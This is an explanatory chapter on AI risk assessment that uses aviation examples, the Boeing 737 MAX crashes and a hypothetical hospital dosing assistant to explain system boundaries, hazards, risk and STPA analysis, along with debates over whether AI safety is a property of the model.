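# System boundaries, safety and security in AI risk assessment

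## What are a system, its boundary and its environment?

Risk assessment means working out what harm a technology could do, how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it. The assessor must first decide what counts as "the system", which is rarely obvious with artificial intelligence (AI). A developer may mean a trained model, while the company that buys it means the product built around the model, and a regulator means the product together with the staff who run it. They will therefore find different dangers and hold different people to account. The vocabulary for defining a system comes from older branches of engineering, where analysts ask what a system could do to its surroundings (safety) and what hostile people in those surroundings could do to the system (security). An aircraft autopilot is a convenient example for learning this vocabulary because its job is narrow and most readers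 already have a rough idea of what it does.

### The autopilot and what surrounds it

An autopilot steers an aircraft without a pilot's hands on the controls. In one common mode, it holds a chosen altitude. Software compares the measured altitude with the chosen one and moves the aircraft's control surfaces to correct any difference. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the autopilot to explain how engineers assess critical systems. Engineers first describe what is outside the autopilot: the airplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, the other equipment on board and the people who deal with the autopilot. They then state the requirements, which are also mostly about things outside the autopilot. For example, "Keep the airplane within this band of altitude" specifies what the airplane must do, but not how the autopilot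 should achieve it.

The autopilot is the *system*. Peter Ladkin's *Integrity*, a chapter on safety-related computer systems, defines a system as a collection of entities that behave, meaning that they react to the system's state and to available information by changing one or the other. The *boundary* separates the entities in the collection from those outside it. The *environment* is everything outside the boundary that interacts with the system, which here means the airframe, the weather, the sensors, the pilots and the passengers.

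A system's *components* are the parts inside its boundary. An autopilot's components might be a computer, its software, a panel with knobs for choosing a mode and an altitude, and the motors that move the control surfaces. Each component is itself a system with its own components. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) stops the subdivision at parts whose internal structure an analyst cannot discern or has no reason to consider. The autopilot is also a component of a larger system, the aircraft, which is itself a component of the air traffic system.

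An *interface* is a stretch of the boundary where something crosses it. Airspeed readings enter the autopilot at one interface, the pilot's selections enter at another, and commands to the control surfaces leave at a third. Interfaces matter because the software's only information is what comes through them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes a flight control system that orders the elevator (the hinged tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) to move by a certain number of degrees and then proceeds as if it had moved. If the elevator jams and the design sends no confirmation back, the software's record of the aircraft is wrong, and its next command is based on that record.

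Authors differ a little over what the environment includes. Leveson and Thomas usually count the things outside the system whose behaviour can affect the system's state. Read strictly, this excludes someone asleep in a house under the approach path, who could be killed in a crash but can't affect the autopilot. They can hardly intend this, since their own list of losses includes damage to objects outside the vehicle. Ladkin's glossary, *Definitions and Terminology*, has a more useful definition for assessing harm. It defines the environment as every outside object that has some relation "of concern" to the system. Objects with only other relations to the system are part of the world but not of its environment. So the environment is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it, including the person asleep in the house.

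### Two meanings of "environment"

In ordinary speech, "the environment" means nature, and the standards that define harm also use the word that way. The IADC Lexicon's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, reprints the definition from two editions of ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards. The 1999 edition defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The 2014 edition drops the word "physical". "Environment" must mean nature in both, because if it meant all surroundings, it would already include people and property, and listing them would be redundant.

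In system analysis, a system's "environment" means everything around it, including nature. Avižienis and colleagues divide the environment of a working computer system into the physical world, administrators (including maintenance staff), users, providers of services to the system, infrastructure such as satellite positioning and electrical power, and intruders. For an aircraft autopilot, these include thunderstorms, mechanics, pilots, sensors, positioning satellites and anybody who tries to tamper with it. A crash that spills fuel into a lake does environmental damage in the everyday sense, but a sudden lurch that breaks a flight attendant's ankle also harms the autopilot's environment in the system-analysis sense. The textbook chapter *Setting a Safety Boundary* lists the natural environment among many things that may need protection, along with people, buildings, information, public image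 and production output.

### Harm, hazard and risk

*Harm* is injury or damage to people, property or the natural world. Leveson and Thomas prefer *loss*, which they use more broadly for the loss of anything that stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose, including a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. An autopilot that stops working and forces the flight to turn back may have caused a loss in their sense without hurting anyone.

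A *hazard* comes one step before harm. Leveson and Thomas define it as a system state, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when it meets the worst conditions the environment can offer. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, compresses the idea into a formula:

Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

Suppose the autopilot starts pushing the nose down without a command. At cruising altitude, in clear air and with an alert crew, the pilots disconnect it and the flight continues. A few hundred feet above the ground, in cloud, the same push could destroy the aircraft. The autopilot is in the same state both times. The definition refers to worst-case conditions so that the analyst counts this state as a hazard without needing to know which conditions the aircraft will meet.

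The *hazard* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives a simpler and widely used definition: "potential source of harm". Leveson objects to definitions of this kind because nearly every state of a system could lead to harm. An aircraft in the air would count as a hazard, and designers could remove that hazard only by keeping aircraft on the ground. She therefore excludes any state that the system must normally be in to do its job. Ladkin raises the same difficulty in his glossary against a definition much like hers, because a routine flight could always meet a storm strong enough to cause a loss of control and would therefore count as a hazard. He says the right refinement is a matter for further research. Leveson's exclusion works well enough in practice, but somebody still has to decide which states the job requires.

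Writers also disagree somewhat about where hazards are. People in aviation often call a mountain in the aircraft's path a hazard. For Leveson, the hazard is the aircraft flying too close to the mountain, which places it in the system or in the system's relation to something outside. Bloomfield and Rushby place hazards in the environment, and give the example of an airplane that pitches down without a command. Stating the boundary explicitly resolves most of this disagreement. The pitching is in the environment if the system is the autopilot alone, but it is a system state if the system is the whole airplane. An analyst who treats the autopilot as the system and wants to keep hazards inside it can write "the autopilot commands a descent that nobody selected".

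A hazard also differs from a failure. A motor that burns out in the hangar has failed but endangers nobody. A hazard can also arise when nothing has failed. If a pilot selects 5,000 feet on a route that crosses a 6,000-foot ridge, an autopilot with no terrain function will hold 5,000 feet as specified, and every component will be working when the aircraft reaches the ridge. Leveson and Thomas give the example of "controlled flight of aircraft into terrain", a hazard that their method can include but that a search for purely technical failures may miss.

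IEC (2013) defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Definitions and Terminology* gives a more exact definition, based on the mathematician Abraham de Moivre's 1711 definition of risk as an expected value. Ladkin applies this to the severity of harm, so that risk is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's severity *s* multiplied by its probability *p*.

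Risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Ladkin mentions an old study that put a passenger's chance of dying on a flight with a certain group of airlines at about 1 in 4.5 million. With 150 people on board, the expected number of deaths per flight is 150 divided by 4.5 million, or one death for every 30,000 flights. That average doesn't show that deaths tend to come a planeload at a time, and Ladkin grants that averages can mislead where rare extreme events are the main worry. He also sees no need to put deaths, money and ruined ecosystems on a single scale. An assessor may instead express risk as a list of values, one for each kind of harm.

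### Threat and vulnerability

The terms so far apply even without an attacker. A *threat* is a possible hostile act, or the actor behind it, that could compromise the system or make it cause harm. Someone who broadcasts false positioning signals at an aircraft is a threat to an autopilot that navigates by such signals. A *vulnerability* is the weakness that lets the act take effect. Avižienis and colleagues define it as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. An autopilot that accepts any positioning signal without checking its origin would have one. Leveson and Thomas point out that an adversary can block a command the aircraft needs, inject one that endangers it, or corrupt the readings that come back.

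Published work uses these terms less neatly than this suggests. Avižienis and colleagues use "threats" for all faults, errors and failures, including non-malicious ones. Under their definition, a system can be vulnerable without an attacker. For example, an autopilot that relies on a single unchecked airspeed reading is vulnerable to ice. They also allow that administrators, as well as intruders, may be malicious, which would include a mechanic authorised to open the autopilot's casing.

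### Moving the pilot across the boundary

Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and its boundary need not follow any physical edge. In an aircraft, a motor in the tail can belong to the autopilot while a sensor mounted beside the computer does not. Leveson says that whoever defines the system can draw the boundary anywhere, although she advises including whatever the designers have some control over. The choice of boundary also determines what counts as the system's state, because the properties worth recording depend on what is inside.

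Suppose the pilot means to select 15,000 feet but dials 5,000. If the boundary encloses only the autopilot, the wrong number comes from the environment and the autopilot follows it correctly. If the system has a fault, it is what Ladkin calls a requirements error, meaning the designers did not provide for a situation that the environment could produce.

If the boundary is drawn to include the pilot, the system becomes what engineers call *sociotechnical*, meaning that its components include people. Ladkin treats both people and machines as agents with functions to perform, so he classes a pilot's lapse, usually called "human error", as a component malfunction, like a circuit board burning out. The pilot still turns the same knob to the same wrong number, but this now counts as a system failure instead of an outside event.

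The available remedies depend on whether the pilot is inside or outside the system boundary. If she is outside, the autopilot's designers can change the panel, perhaps by requiring the pilot to confirm a low altitude, but must otherwise assume that she is competent. If she is inside, the analyst must also examine her training, rest and procedures. Ladkin splits an operator's action into six steps (perceive, attend, reason, decide, intend, act) and reports that aviation has examples of failure at every step. These failures need different remedies: a pilot who never saw the altitude display needs a different fix from one who read it correctly but reasoned badly.

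Widening the boundary to include the pilot gives a fuller account of how accidents happen, but it makes any single figure for their probability harder to defend. Traditional methods calculate the risk of an accident from the failure probabilities of components, which assumes that components fail at random with some stable frequency. Leveson and Thomas hold that people and software do not satisfy this assumption. Since much of an autopilot is software, a figure for the autopilot alone was already doubtful.

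The loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 looks different depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. Leveson and Thomas recount that a pressure probe on the outside of the aircraft iced over, so the autopilot could no longer determine the airspeed and shut itself off. The electronic flight controls kept working but switched to a mode without protection against a stall, the condition in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. An analyst who draws the boundary around the autopilot finds ice in the environment, a missing input and a shutdown, but little else. An analyst who includes the flight controls and the crew would study the handover, including whether the pilots could tell which protections they still had. Analysing the autopilot alone would reveal little about confusion over modes, which Leveson and Thomas say has contributed to many accidents.

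AI developers supply one model as a component for many different products, so, unlike the developers of the autopilot, they cannot describe its environment in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the developers of each application must describe it instead. The people in that environment are often untrained members of the public rather than trained pilots, and some may be hostile.

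## Why does an AI system's safety depend on its environment?

Suppose a company supplies the same language model to two customers. A publisher uses it to write quiz questions for nursing students, and a hospital uses it to draft medication orders. For both, the model writes "50 milligrams" when the correct dose is 5. The publisher can print a correction, but the hospital's order could kill a patient unless a pharmacist catches the error. Examining the model alone would not reveal this difference in harm, because the model made the same mistake both times.

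Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety is for this reason a property of a system in its surroundings. They use "mechanism" for the thing an engineer builds, such as a program or a trained model. Safety concerns harm to whatever lies outside the mechanism, so anyone who wants to list the possible harms has to look outside. Whether an output does harm also depends on what happens to it afterwards: who reads it, which machine acts on it and whether anything catches a mistake. A claim like "this model is safe" is therefore incomplete. A complete one would look something like this:

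Mechanism M, used in environment E, causes harm H no more often than rate r.

Leave out E, and nobody can say which harms belong under H or estimate r.

An AI system's safety depends on its environment even if hazards are in the system, as Leveson holds, because those hazards cause accidents only under the wrong environmental conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby place all hazards in the environment, so safety depends on it in their view too.

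### What the aviation regulator certifies

Bloomfield and Rushby's evidence comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airplanes, engines and propellers. The FAA assesses software as part of a particular function, in a particular airplane, for a particular kind of operation, rather than certifying it separately. A company could not get an altitude-holding program certified and then sell it for use in any cockpit.

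Some components, such as engines and propellers, can have certificates of their own. A plausible explanation is that an engine does one job under conditions that vary within known limits, whereas a program's effects depend almost entirely on what it controls.

Software makers still have to meet general quality standards, such as disciplined coding, testing and version tracking. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to requiring good metal in an aircraft part. They think much of what AI developers call assurance is of this kind. It is worth having, but it doesn't show that a system is right for its purpose.

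### Eight steps from the environment to the assurance case

Engineers of critical systems have a routine for connecting a mechanism to its environment. Bloomfield and Rushby simplify it to eight steps:

1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the conditions the system will meet and the people who will operate it.
2. **System requirements.** They state what effects the system should have on that environment.
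3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm.
4. **Safety requirements.** They set constraints and tolerable failure rates. In civil aviation, for example, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard. A remedy can bring its own hazards: a fire suppression system in the electronics bay may itself fail. The engineers therefore repeat the earlier steps until the results stop changing.
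6. **System specification.** They describe how the system will work, and report any new hazard they come across so that others can revisit the requirements.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build the system and establish that it satisfies the safety requirements, using mathematical proof, code review, tests or monitors that check it while it runs.
8. **Assurance case.** They assemble the argument and evidence that all this was enough, so that somebody can decide whether to put the system into service.

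Validation means checking that the engineers wrote the right requirements, and verification means checking that the system meets them. Aviation is very good at verification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed, even though the methods are mostly slow, expensive versions of code review and testing. They trace all modern failures of aircraft systems to requirements validation, sometimes together with mistakes in the four steps before it. This is a sweeping claim, but their main example, the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, can be checked against the official investigations.

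### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had, and these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from just one angle-of-attack sensor could trigger it. If the pilots countered the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

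On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2019) reported that Indonesian investigators had found a badly calibrated replacement sensor on the aircraft. The stabilizer pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed with 157 people on board.

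Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety analysis and gives a somewhat different account in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had listed uncommanded MCAS movement as a hazard but rated it "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem quickly.

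Boeing tested that expectation in a simulator by moving the stabilizer the way MCAS would. The pilots felt the control column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause such a movement. A false reading also makes the captain's control column shake, as it would before a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. On the accident flights, the crews faced all of this at once. None of the three crews the NTSB looked at responded as Boeing had assumed, including a different crew that had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely.

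The rating determined how much further work Boeing had to do. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, notes in its final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously (quoted in AirInsight).

Bloomfield and Rushby's diagnosis is broadly right, though "not dealt with" is too simple. Boeing identified the hazard but misjudged the environment in which it would occur. The sensor and the pilots are both outside MCAS, and the analysis left out much of how the sensor would affect the pilots. As a result, the safety requirements were too weak, and validation didn't catch the problem. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software departed from its specification, so better verification would probably not have helped. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were also consistent with FAA guidance, so a description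 of the environment can satisfy the rules and still be wrong.

The analysis was also too narrow. An international panel found that the certification process had not evaluated MCAS as a "complete and integrated function", according to Fox Business' *FAA approved Boeing's 737 Max but failed to properly review it*. In its summary of its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue. Boeing said in a statement on the Lion Air report that the revised MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading and would never push harder than the pilots could override with the control column. These changes alter what the software is designed to do rather than repair code that had malfunctioned.

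### Unknown uses and learned behaviour

Boeing knew that MCAS would fly in a 737 with two trained pilots. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot be that specific in step 1, because it doesn't know whether a customer will use the model for quizzes or prescriptions. Without a known environment, the developer cannot complete the next four steps, because requirements describe effects on the environment, hazard analysis depends on both the environment and the requirements, and safety requirements have to address the hazards. Engineers of self-driving cars can restrict a vehicle to stated conditions, known as its operational design domain, but general-purpose models are attractive largely because they have no such limits. Steps 1 to 5 therefore fall to application developers, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask which general claims about a model would most help those developers.

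Specification and verification (steps 6 and 7) are difficult for another reason. Programmers can explain why an autopilot responds to a reading as it does because they wrote its rules, but a trained model learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can yet explain in detail how it will arrive at a particular answer. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about 50–50. Commercial aviation tolerates roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about a billion hours of failure-free operation, or around 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running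 at once, the test would take more than a century.

Aviation avoids this problem because its engineers understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if the engineers' analysis makes them 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, *n* failure-free hours can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. The engineers can also start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify the next. A developer who cannot explain how a model works has no comparable basis for confidence before the tests begin.

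Most uses of AI do not need the reliability of an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a failure rate of around one in a thousand might count as weak assurance, and around one in a million as modest. Testing alone looks more practical at the weaker end of that range. But a failure rate from testing is valid only if the tests are a random sample of real use, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know how often each kind of use occurs. A model might answer 99.9 percent of test questions correctly and do much worse on a hospital's prescriptions, because the test set contained few questions like them. The unknown environment therefore undermines verification as well as the first five steps.

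They prefer to trust the model less and check it from outside. The hospital could install a conventional program that rejects any dose above a fixed limit for each drug. Engineers can understand and verify such a program completely, whatever the model does. Outside checks work best where an answer is easier to check than to produce. They work less well for essays or legal advice, where the checker may itself have to be an AI model.

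### The same request from two people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in Normal Tech, they argue that, with few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email's text is usually ordinary, and the criminal doesn't need to show the model the link or attachment.

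A manager might ask an AI model to write a short email telling Dana that her project deadline has moved to Friday and that she must open the attached schedule today. A thief who plans to attach malicious software might make the same request in the same words. The model's developer can train it to help both or refuse both, but cannot train it to help only the manager, because the two requests are identical.

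People outside the model may have more evidence. Dana's employer can scan the attachment. The company that hosts the model might notice that one account has requested 400 such emails, each to a stranger at a different firm. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both kinds of defence. They consider it much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than each request as it arrives, particularly when investigators can also see the attack that followed.

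The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever asks for them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They add that many developers refuse to generate any nude images, and they consider this a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

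This correction weakens the slogan in their title. A developer can sensibly build a refusal into a model that cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones, provided that honest users lose little. How much they lose then matters more than whether safety is "really" a property of the model. Cullen (2024) argues roughly this in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. Sometimes it makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

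### Capabilities that are dangerous almost anywhere

Detailed help with building a biological weapon is the usual counterexample to the claim that an AI system's safety depends on its environment. Few people have a legitimate need for such help, and one successful attack could kill thousands. A developer with millions of users can assume that some are hostile without knowing anything about the rest. It can then assess what the most dangerous users could do with the model and, for practical purposes, treat the result as a property of the model.

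Leading developers organise much of their safety work around this idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews the resulting literature. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels identify capabilities that require safeguards. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are a recurring concern. One widely used definition of catastrophic harm requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Some researchers have also drafted "inability" arguments, which aim to show that a model isn't capable enough to cause a given harm, for example through cyberattacks.

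An inability argument comes closest to a safety claim about a model alone. If a model cannot help anybody build a weapon, its developer need not know who will use it. But the argument covers only that harm, and it stops holding once a more capable model arrives. It must also hold for any tools and extra training that a determined user might add, so it still depends on some assumptions about the environment. If the model does have the capability, the developer must argue from safeguards instead. These include safeguards in the model, such as training it to refuse, and safeguards outside it, such as restricting who may use it.

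In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical that AI models add much to the risk of biological weapons. They argued that the information was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. They also thought that the only way to guarantee a model wouldn't help was for it to refuse all bioengineering questions. The first argument is an empirical claim about how much a model helps, and a more capable model could make it false. The second depends on requiring a guarantee, but a developer might reasonably accept refusals that stop most dangerous requests and block some legitimate research.

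Feakins and colleagues, who write as safety engineers, object that many of the safety arguments developers publish amount to the claim that testers found no dangerous behaviour before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test flights did not crash. Yet in their own worked example, they control the risk of weapons assistance largely by training the model. They first use human ratings of its answers, then add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it responds. So people who share Bloomfield and Rushby's background also see a place for safeguards inside the model.

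The paper's example lists weapons capabilities as a "hazardous event", which is a little odd, because the paper defines a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and a capability is not an event. The event would be somebody using the model's help to make a weapon, which happens in the model's environment. Testing the capability is still useful for measuring how much the model could help that person, but it doesn't measure how likely the event is.

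### Worst cases and representative cases

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that a system's capabilities can cause harm even when nothing has failed, and give weapons research and election manipulation as examples. They criticize governments and developers for concentrating on such cases. They regard the most extreme threats, such as an AI takeover of society, as remote. Someone who disagrees with that forecast can still accept their argument about method.

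In their 2024 conference paper, Bloomfield and Rushby apply the argument to the Seoul Commitments, safety pledges linked to an international AI summit. Because the environment is unknown, the commitments are in effect written for a hostile one, a highly dangerous application and a catastrophic result. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach plausible but find no explanation of how these cases were chosen. Studies that start from healthcare, law or education identify very different hazards, including unfair treatment and economic damage.

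Nuclear engineers also design for worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami. They have to justify the choice by showing that a plant that can withstand that event can also withstand others of its kind, such as smaller waves. A test for help with weapons gives no such assurance about a language model's other dangers. A model could refuse every question about pathogens and still get a drug dose wrong by a factor of ten. Even without hostile users, a service giving a billion answers a day would injure 1,000 people daily if one answer in a million contained an error that caused an injury.

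Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers and governments to analyse representative uses as well as the worst cases, and to apply all eight steps to each one. Somebody would have to decide which uses are representative, and a handful could never cover everything customers do with a general-purpose model. But even one example would require the analyst to describe a real environment. For the hospital's medication orders, the description would include how often pharmacists catch a wrong dose, which a test of weapons knowledge would not measure.

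## How is the boundary of an AI system drawn?

An analyst who records how often pharmacists catch a wrong dose treats the pharmacists as part of the environment. But the hospital employs them and sets their hours, so it could just as well treat them as part of the system and ask how they might catch more errors. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches, bases this choice on what the designers can control. STPA could serve as the hazard analysis in Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, and several research groups have tried it on AI.

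### A tenfold overdose

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that suggests doses of medicine. It consists of a language model and some ordinary software, which sends the model the name of the drug, the diagnosis and the patient's weight. One evening a nurse admits a baby who weighs 4.2 kilograms and enters the weight as 42. A colleague corrects the hospital's record twenty minutes later, but the assistant uses its own copy of the record, which the software updates only at 3 a.m.

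At 10 p.m. a doctor asks for the dose of a drug given to children at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The model multiplies 10 by the outdated weight of 42 kilograms and suggests 420 milligrams, ten times the correct dose. The screen doesn't show which weight the model used. The doctor has seen the corrected weight on the chart and assumes the assistant has it too, so she accepts the suggestion. No pharmacist works at night, and a nurse gives the baby the drug.

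### STPA, step by step

The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. For the hospital, the first loss would be a patient's death or injury, and another might be a leak of medical records. Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning components or causes at this stage, so "the model miscalculates a dose" doesn't belong on the list. A loss may depend partly on things that the designers don't control.

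The analyst then sets the boundary. Leveson and Thomas say it should enclose "the parts of the system over which the system designers have some control", because the analysis is supposed to lead to design changes and designers can change only what they control. At a nuclear power plant, for example, whether a release of radioactive material kills anybody depends on the wind and on how many people live nearby. Engineers can't control the wind and may not be able to control how many people live nearby, but they can control the release, so they treat it as the hazard.

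Leveson gives a similar example in *Engineering a Safer World*, in which people gradually move closer to a chemical plant because their jobs are nearby or the land is cheap. The plant's designers cannot stop them, but a local government could through zoning. Including the local government in the system would give the analyst more hazards to consider and more ways to prevent them.

A good starting boundary for the overdose encloses the whole clinical service: the assistant, the records, the staff and the procedures they follow. *Safety III* treats hospital protocols and electronic records as products of engineering, whether or not anyone in the hospital thinks of the work that way.

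The analyst next states the hazards as conditions of the whole system. One hazard would be "the service gives a patient more of a drug than is safe for the patient's actual weight". It would be a mistake to list "the assistant's copy of the weight is out of date" as a hazard, because it is only one cause of the overdose, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook others, such as a nurse misreading a label. Leveson and Thomas also suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, because omissions are harder to see in a long list.

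Inverting a hazard produces a *constraint*, a condition that the system must satisfy. For example, the service must not give a patient more of a drug than is safe for the patient's actual weight. If it does, a second constraint requires staff to find out and treat the patient in time. Neither constraint names a solution, because someone who writes "install a dose alarm" this early may never consider a better one.

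The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Hospital managers set rules for the staff, doctors order drugs, nurses give them, and information about the patient's weight and condition travels back up. Each controller, human or machine, acts on a *process model*, its current picture of what it controls. The assistant's process model contained a weight of 42 kilograms, and the doctor's contained the false assumption that the assistant had the right weight. No feedback would have corrected either model before 3 a.m.

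With the diagram finished, the analyst takes each command in turn and looks for *unsafe control actions*, meaning circumstances in which giving or withholding the command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recognise four kinds and say that the list is provably complete:

- **A necessary command is missing.** The doctor does not cancel the order before the nurse gives the drug.
- **A command causes a hazard.** The doctor orders 420 milligrams for a baby who weighs 4.2 kilograms.
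- **The timing or order is wrong.** A nurse gives the second dose two hours after the first, although the drug requires a gap of six.
- **The action stops too soon or lasts too long.** A nurse leaves a drip running after the patient has received the full dose.

Each entry describes the patient's real condition. The doctor's false belief about it belongs in the final step, where the analyst writes *loss scenarios* explaining how the unsafe action could happen. The doctor might order 420 milligrams because the copied weight was old and the screen didn't show that, or because she had stopped checking after months of good suggestions. In other scenarios, a correct command is carried out incorrectly, as when the doctor orders 42 milligrams and a nurse sets the pump to 420.

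The analyst keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. If the hospital did have a night pharmacist, the analyst would still record the order for 420 milligrams, because a pharmacist can miss an error. STPA is designed to identify worst cases, and it doesn't include estimates of their likelihood. Analysts use its control diagrams and unsafe actions in the same way for security.

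### Three boundaries around one overdose

Suppose instead that the model's developer investigates and draws the boundary around the model. The developer might define the hazard as "the model suggests a dose that is too high for the weight in the request". This did not happen, because 420 milligrams is correct for the 42 kilograms given in the request. If the developer instead defined the hazard by the patient's actual weight, then it did happen, but the model never received that weight and the developer cannot supply it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes more generally that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard.

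The company that built the product would draw a wider boundary, around the model, the copied record and the screen. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper on software with machine-learning parts, describes a hazard that fits this case, in which the software produces faulty information. The matching constraint is that the software must either avoid doing so or warn the user. The company would quickly find the 3 a.m. update, but it would still have to make assumptions about the doctor, much as Boeing did about its pilots.

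| Boundary | What remains outside | What the analyst calls the cause | Remedies the analyst can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The product's other software, the record, the hospital | A wrong weight in the request | Train the model to state the weight it used and to ask for the patient's age |
| Product | The staff, their procedures and the hospital's own record | A copy of the weight that was hours old, and a screen that hid it | Fetch the weight for every request, display it with the time of entry, and cap doses by age |
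| Whole clinical service | The drug's manufacturer, the health ministry, the patient's illness | A correction that reached the chart but not the assistant, a doctor who assumed otherwise, and no second check at night | The remedies above, where suppliers will cooperate, plus a second nurse to check infants' doses and a pharmacist at night |

All three accounts are true. The cheapest remedy is probably to fetch the current weight for every request, which the product company can do without hiring anybody. But that would not have helped if nobody had noticed the typing error, whereas a second nurse comparing the dose with the baby in front of her might have caught it.

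A wide boundary doesn't guarantee a better analysis, either. An analyst who draws the hospital as four boxes marked "managers", "doctors", "nurses" and "software" could spend weeks studying staffing and never learn about the 3 a.m. update. With a wider boundary, the analyst finds the narrower causes only by also looking inside the boxes.

### Describing what stays outside

Wherever analysts draw the boundary, they have to know something about what lies outside it. Leveson illustrates this with an automatic door. In any setting, the door must not close on a person. In a building, it must also let people escape from a fire. On a train, it must stay shut while the train is moving between stations, but passengers may still need to get out between stations in an emergency. Someone who studied the door alone would see that it could close on a person, but would miss the dangers of a burning building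 or a moving train.

Engineers of self-driving cars handle the problem by writing a statement of the car's operational design domain, or permitted conditions. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes writing such a statement for AI systems in general. She argues, much as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that assessing a general-purpose model without one is intractable. Her statement has five categories:

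- **Application.** This is the field of use, such as human health or finance. A model with several intended uses needs a separate risk assessment for each.
- **Users.** The category covers everybody with a part in the system, including the people whose data trained it and the people its outputs concern. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", because the phrase alone doesn't say what the human is there to do.
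- **Interfaces.** Khlaaf calls these "vectors". They are the places where harm can enter or spread, such as sensors, training data, screens and connections to other software.
- **Protected characteristics.** These include age, disability, race and sex.
- **Assets.** These are things the organisation needs to protect, such as data, equipment and money.

In a risk assessment, the categories are the columns of a table and each hazard has a row. Assessors have to consider every category, even those that don't look risky. Khlaaf gives the example of a program that classifies images of skin as cancerous or not, trained on data that did not properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is using it on a patient who isn't white. The application is human health, the interface is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The potential effect is that the program misses a cancer.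 Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The designers then make changes and the assessors rate the hazard again, repeating the process until no unacceptable risk remains.

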